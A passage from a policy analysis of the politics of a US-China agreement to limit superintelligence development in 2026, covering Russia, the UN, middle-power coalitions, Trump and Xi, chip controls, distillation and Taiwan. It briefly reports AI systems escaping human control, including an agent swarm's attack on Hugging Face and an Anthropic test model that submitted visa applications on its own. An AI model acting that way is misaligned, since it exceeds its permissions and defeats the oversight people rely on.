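The United States also cannot lift all the sanctions on its own, because many are European. European governments, including Ukraine's, would probably object if it rewarded Russia for accepting limits on a technology Russia could not build anyway. If AI became part of a general peace settlement and that settlement broke down over territory, the AI provisions could fail too.

A smaller commitment seems more realistic. Russia could promise not to host unregistered clusters or foreign AI projects that the agreement forbids, and to accept inspection of any large civilian data centre. In return, it would have the right to see and question the evidence that the United States and China were complying, but no veto. This would protect what matters most to Russia without restricting its drones or requiring sanctions relief at the start. Russia might refuse because the arrangement would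 rank it below China. The talks on nuclear risks that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen would be a reasonable place to find out whether Russia would accept.

### The United Nations in the autumn of 2026

In September, 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's opening debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes AI governance developing at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, the US-Chinese deal on incidents, and UN processes open to everyone. The centre thinks the coalitions and the US-Chinese deal might eventually come together in the UN.

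On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the council that "the dangers are real and imminent" (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do.

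Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for governments to assess frontier models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Russia, China and the United States could all support such a ban, since they already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would not address the risk of a model escaping control on its own.

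The governments were further apart than the experts. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua, he also said that fast progress was not a reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more international cooperation and for giving equal weight to development and security. Repkin thought the Council was the wrong place for the subject, because Western countries dominate it and Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. He objected to treating military AI only as a source of risk, saying it also had advantages in reliability and speed.

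Russia then took its own draft resolution to the General Assembly, where the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). The draft calls for developing countries to have more access to AI and opposes making it the privilege of a few states or companies. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that it expressly excludes military uses.

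That exclusion matches Russia's preference elsewhere for broad rules on sharing civilian AI and few on weapons. The vote also shows where an agreement between two superpowers might meet resistance. Russia won 58% of the votes cast for or against, many of them presumably from countries that want more AI and have no frontier developers to restrain. These governments could see a halt as rich countries blocking others from advances they have already made themselves. Offering these governments a share of the benefits from permitted AI would address that concern better than warning them about extinction.

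The General Assembly cannot bind countries to an agreement they do not accept. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. If the United States and China stayed out of a treaty against superintelligence, it would likewise fail to bind the countries whose participation matters most.

Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. He had also wanted governments to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but in Geneva they postponed that decision. Countries might agree on a framework of principles within a year, but almost certainly not on limits with inspections.

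### Coalitions without Washington or Beijing

Some governments have acted without waiting for the superpowers. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to allow outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

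OpenAI and Anthropic take part in the Paris Call, which gives it some reach into the United States even though the government has not signed. Alerts from those two companies could help countries that have no frontier developers. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and two of the largest owners of AI chips have not joined.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it largely as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries. It could give those countries the voice they would lack in a two-member council. It would be poorly suited to inspecting American data centres, because Washington opposes global governance of AI and would be unlikely to trust an organisation that China founded and hosted.

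Amadori, Alfour and colleagues argue in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) that middle powers could form a coalition against superintelligence and use their economic weight to get the superpowers to join. Their strongest leverage is the chip supply chain. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stopped all sales of AI chips and the means to make them, and computing capacity stayed flat for two years instead of growing 2.6-fold a year, the superpowers would have about 15% of the compute otherwise expected.

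An embargo would slow the race but might not stop it, because the chips already in the United States could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 24 days. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, and chipmakers everywhere need American software and machines. These governments seem unlikely to risk that relationship unless a large part of the American public already wanted a halt.

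A coalition could have a more modest effect by agreeing on rules that the superpowers later adopt. The 1997 landmine treaty began this way. Canada and other countries negotiated it outside the UN convention that now handles autonomous weapons, because that convention's consensus rule had prevented a ban. Around 160 countries joined the treaty, but the United States, China and Russia did not. Russia has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and five European countries near Russia have since left the treaty. Unlike a ban on landmines, which saves lives even if some armies ignore it, a ban on superintelligence might not work if some states ignore it.

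### Whose signature should be essential

Negotiators can choose which countries must ratify an agreement before it takes effect, and this choice may matter more than which countries they invite. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are not parties, so the treaty has not entered into force. If an AI agreement required Russia's ratification, Russia could keep it from taking effect and demand major concessions in return for joining.

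The United States and China have to be founding members, because neither would stop while the other continued. The main chip-making countries probably should be too, or should at least have binding export rules in place by the time the agreement takes effect. There are few of these countries, and without them outsiders could build up a large stock of chips in the agreement's first years. Russia could then join when it chose, on terms that gave it access to the evidence from the first day. To protect themselves, the founders could include a clause that let them review the limits if any country outside the agreement had more than a set number of chips, say 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could estimate Russia's total from export records and satellite images without its permission, though smuggling would make the estimate uncertain.

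## Obstacles in Washington and Beijing

Any agreement would need the United States and China as founders, and by early December 2026 neither president had proposed a limit on AI training. President Trump opposed strict regulation but said he could accept some "guardrails". President Xi promoted the use of AI throughout the economy while repeatedly saying that people must stay in control of it. Their governments also disagreed over chips, copied models and Taiwan.

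### What President Trump has said and done

In September Trump was arguing mainly with American AI companies. Amodei warned in an essay on 12 September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. The next day Trump warned against slowing AI down, though he did not reject every safeguard (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*).

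By 14 September Trump was less accommodating. The Vindicator's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026) quotes posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that he also wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

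On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi said that day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). Neither man proposed a limit, so the statements are compatible, but Trump claimed more agreement than Xi had expressed in public.

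Trump sounded more flexible in a CBS interview in November, a few days after the midterm elections. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats. But he objected to rules that would drop the country to "a deep second position", and claimed that China had none (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). That last claim is wrong, because since August 2023 Chinese companies have had to assess and register many AI services before offering them to the public, although the rules mostly concern political content.

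Ten days later, in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he said the United States opposed, and would not allow, "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle SI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

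The wording matters because a president who opposes "globalist" regulation might still accept American rules and a bargain with Beijing, while one who opposes "robust" regulation would reject nearly everything in the MIRI draft. "Robust" has better support, since Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) took the same word from White House pool reports.

The administration has restricted AI more than these statements suggest. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto secret licensing system. It grew out of a 2 June executive order that set up a "voluntary framework", whose terms the government has not published. Trump boasted in September that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad,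 or potentially bad" things.

He therefore seems willing to control particular models, and his main stated objection to general rules is that China would not follow them. An agreement that bound both countries would answer that objection in principle, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the danger is a hoax.

### The accord and Clayton's task force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord for the companies to police their own AI development, with internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

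A few days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton said its purpose was to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and to put the American people's interests first (Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026)). He presumably used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. The task force is also meant to prevent too much regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

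The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", so loss of control is at least on the agenda. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

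One of the task force's vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate delayed notification.

This system could be more useful for diplomacy than the study. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that an American company has not disclosed, so the incident channel needs a system like this. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require government involvement.

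### Congress and the public

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. The Senate approved New START in 2010 with 71 votes but rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, when it won 48. A president could avoid the Senate by making political commitments instead of a treaty, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but the next president could abandon them as easily. Either way, a limit on private companies' training runs would probably need a new American law.

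Members of Congress disagree about how to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to government testing before deployment. Senator Sanders has since called for a ban on superintelligence. Meanwhile, states have begun regulating AI themselves, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

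In November 2026, members of Congress were pushing for stricter export controls on China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid an alleged espionage scandal, which Business Standard says emboldened China hawks. Beijing denied that the woman involved was a spy (Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Huang had helped shape the White House's approach to China and had described the risks of AI as overblown. His departure weakens opposition both to chip controls, which make a deal with China harder, and to safety rules, which make one easier.

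American voters are more cautious about AI than their president. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults, and 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

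Both polls are more than a year old, and the second came from an organisation that campaigns for a ban and combined two quite different answers in its headline figure. Neither question was about an agreement with China, which some respondents might reject as soon as a politician called it a concession. In a more recent Gallup poll, from March 2026, nearly half of respondents said they "strongly oppose" building AI data centres in their area. People can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence, but a candidate looking for votes may treat the two kinds of opposition alike.

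### What Xi's government has said and done

In 2026, Xi used the phrase "human control" at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li had proposed a year earlier, and again at the White House. In Shenzhen he made the same appeal while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)).

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). This could be a real change, since a general AI law appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. The new standards could also cover training, whereas the 2023 rules leave out research that a company does not offer to the public. Nobody outside the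 government knows yet how strict the standards will be.

Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The second warning is very close to MIRI's.

Meanwhile, China is promoting AI heavily. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Xi told business leaders in Shenzhen that large models had "emerged in large numbers", and he described AI and the digital economy to the other presidents and prime ministers as "the engines of innovation-driven growth" (Prokerala). None of this requires superintelligence. Factories can make good use of existing models,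 and China could keep most of "AI Plus" if it accepted a limit on training.

Chinese officials have reason to fear that a freeze would make the American lead permanent. According to Epoch AI, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. American companies would also keep the better models under a freeze. Goldstein and Salib think Beijing would not accept such terms.

However, China is only months behind the United States in models, a far smaller gap than in chips. A freeze on training would stop the United States from using its chips to widen its lead in models, so China might lose less from a freeze than from an open race. China would still have fewer chips to run existing models, and it would probably reject a freeze that didn't address that.

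### Is Beijing's safety language sincere?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Party members read the journal for guidance, so the essay is better evidence of official thinking than a speech to foreign leaders, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

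The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing's concern about losing control of AI could be sincere out of self-interest. An AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule, and the Party has spent years suppressing much smaller threats. But the think tank suspects that Beijing worries mostly about American companies rushing out new models, because it believes its own companies are under control. Chinese leaders could therefore fear losing control of AI and still conclude that only the Americans needed to stop.

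The same words are useful to Beijing whether or not anyone there believes them, because they make Washington look reckless, appeal to developing countries and support China's claim that export controls have more to do with competition than safety. When the state broadcaster asked Washington to keep competition and safety apart before the September talks, it also attacked Anthropic. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab adds that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many different ways, so an official can promise to prevent it and mean something an American would not recognise.

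China's record on earlier commitments is mixed. In September 2024 it did not endorse a blueprint for the responsible military use of AI that about 60 countries supported. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the pledge on nuclear weapons.

Beijing's language on AI safety is probably both sincere and tactical, as such language usually is in arms control. Models that anyone can download free of charge are central to China's AI strategy, and some experts took Xi's remarks on safety as a hint that he might restrict them if security problems arose. If Beijing stopped the release of a leading open model because testers had found it dangerous, that would be better evidence of sincerity than another speech, because Beijing would be giving up something it values.

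### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, and a rule issued shortly before the Shenzhen summit restricts this remote access by requiring American licences for advanced chips going to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to hold back China's development, and it is largely right, since many of their American supporters say so openly.

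The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Trump and Xi met days after the new rule and, according to AsiaOne, agreed that people should take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump also regards at least some of the controls as negotiable. In December 2025 he let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

Under an agreement, the United States could license chips for Chinese data centres that accept inspectors, but this would make a breakout easier. Another million H100-equivalents would shorten the time China's chips need to perform 10²⁸ FLOP from 5.6 months to about 3.5. Access to monitored data centres in other countries would be a safer offer, because the host could cut it off if China broke the agreement. The November rule restricts such access, so Washington can now offer it in negotiations.

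### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is much cheaper than independently discovering how to produce answers that good. Developers everywhere distill their own models, and the practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

After Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, White House officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and described the copying as "industrial-scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. According to the Reuters report *China taps US AI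 models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Washington has done little about the Chinese models themselves. It considered acting against the open ones, but American technology companies objected, and the voluntary framework exempts those models. American models therefore face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do.

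An agreement on training limits would not settle the dispute. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each contain 2 billion tokens, and training a model with 100 billion parameters on them takes:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about an eighth of the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval, so inspectors might never see it. American companies would have to look for suspicious accounts, and Beijing would have to act on their complaints.

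But the dispute need not block an agreement either. If American companies stopped training better models, there would be nothing new to copy. Chinese developers could still use distillation to catch up with existing models, and Washington could decide to tolerate that. This would be a fairly small concession to address China's fear of permanent second place, although OpenAI and Anthropic would certainly object to bearing the loss.

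### The San Francisco Declaration

In mid-November, days before the summit, the United States and eight other governments agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China (EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), summarising the Financial Times). To Beijing, the signatories of this San Francisco Declaration must look like a coalition to keep China behind, and the timing is unlikely to have eased that suspicion.

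The supply-chain group that excludes China is more an irritant than an obstacle. Any agreement on chips would require governments to know who makes them, who buys them and where they go, and the group could provide much of that information because it already studies its supply chains. Its members could even offer China a reliable supply of chips for registered data centres in return for China's production records. However, the more these governments and their companies come to depend on excluding China, the harder it will be for them to change course.

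### Taiwan

The dispute over Taiwan is the one most likely to wreck an agreement. In July 2024, after a single round of nuclear arms control talks with the United States, China suspended them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It could also suspend AI talks, or send home the inspectors at its data centres, and American officials would have to decide whether China was protesting or had started to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement.

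Neither government could trade Taiwan for limits on AI. Xi could not give up China's claim to the island without weakening his hold on power. If Washington reduced its support for Taiwan in return for Chinese limits, Japan and South Korea would wonder whether they would be the next to lose American support, and an agreement needs both countries' help to control the supply of chips.

The two governments could only try to keep the issues separate. They might promise in advance to continue inspections and keep the incident channel open during any other dispute, as the United States and the Soviet Union kept the hotline open through crises. China's record suggests that it would struggle to keep such a promise, because it suspends talks to show displeasure. A war over Taiwan would end any agreement and probably most of the world's production of AI chips.

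### Three objections to a deal

Many American opponents think that China would cheat. Proponents reply that an agreement does not require trust, because inspectors would check compliance and the United States could resume training if they found a violation. The Center for American Progress says that the two governments need only understand how severe the danger is to both of them. Inspection could work at large data centres, but it is a poor safeguard against secret research, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. China has the same worry about the United States, which has more chips to cheat with.

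Another objection is that an agreement would constrain democracies more than autocracies. In the United States, the limit would be a public law that courts would enforce. Journalists would look for violations, and employees could report their employers with some hope of protection. The Chinese government could write the same limit into law and then order a company to ignore it.

Proponents can accept this and still favour an agreement, because deterrence does not require equal scrutiny. In the earlier example, the threat to resume development outweighed the gain from cheating if the chance of detection was above about 25%. Suppose inspectors, journalists and spies would discover 80% of American violations but only 40% of Chinese ones. The arrangement would be unfair, but both governments would still do better by complying. If the Chinese figure were 15%, China would do better by cheating,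 and the objection would succeed. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how good the inspections are.

Beijing sees the imbalance the other way round. China's state broadcaster called for independent audits of companies such as Anthropic before Washington asked China to accept any limits. Chinese negotiators can also point out that a new American president might abandon the agreement, as one did with the Iran nuclear deal, while Xi may still be in office.

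The third objection comes from people who distrust both governments. The agreement's technical body would know where every large cluster was, who worked on forbidden research and what they were doing. Washington and Beijing would control that body and could veto any attempt to restrain them. They could use its powers to protect favoured companies, silence researchers and keep other countries dependent on them. The agreement, meant as an emergency measure, could become permanent if the two governments no longer had any reason to end it.

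Proponents reply that the alternative could concentrate power much further, since whoever controlled a superintelligence would need no partner. This is the weakest of the three replies, because the MIRI draft has no end date and gives outsiders no vote. Negotiators could improve the draft by letting other countries see the evidence, publishing the technical body's decisions and making the research ban lapse unless both legislatures renewed it. The renewal requirement would be a safeguard only in the United States, because China's legislature would approve whatever the Party wanted.

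### What could change the politics

Evidence might persuade Beijing more than argument would. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed and how it is responding. She calls the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September dialogue with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions from the Chinese side. The briefing would be easy to give, though OpenAI might dislike it, and would show that Washington was willing to discuss its own companies' failures.

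A Chinese offer could do the same in Washington. Bessent said he ruled out a pause because China would not join one, and nobody will know whether Chinese cooperation would change his answer until Xi proposes a specific limit that inspectors could check. China's new safety standards would be a natural starting point.

A serious accident would probably prompt both governments to act sooner than any briefing would, but the July attack shows that their response might be limited. The attack led to pauses at OpenAI, investigations by state attorneys general and calls for hearings in Congress, but two months later the president was still calling the danger a hoax. An accident might also worsen relations between the two countries if each blamed the other.

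American politics could shift in the meantime. Opposition to data centres gives politicians in both parties a reason to criticise AI companies, and Clayton's task force has to finish its work by February. If the task force concluded that American rules alone could not remove the threat of losing control of AI, Trump could present talks with China as his own idea. In February he would have about 23 months left in office, nearly twice as long as New START took to negotiate, though an AI treaty would have no predecessors to build on.

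If neither government is interested, the Center for American Progress wants companies, scientists and other countries to continue the discussion until one of the governments is, as climate campaigners did when major governments were hostile. Meanwhile, these groups could agree on what "loss of control" means in English and Chinese, which officials do not appear to have done in their talks.
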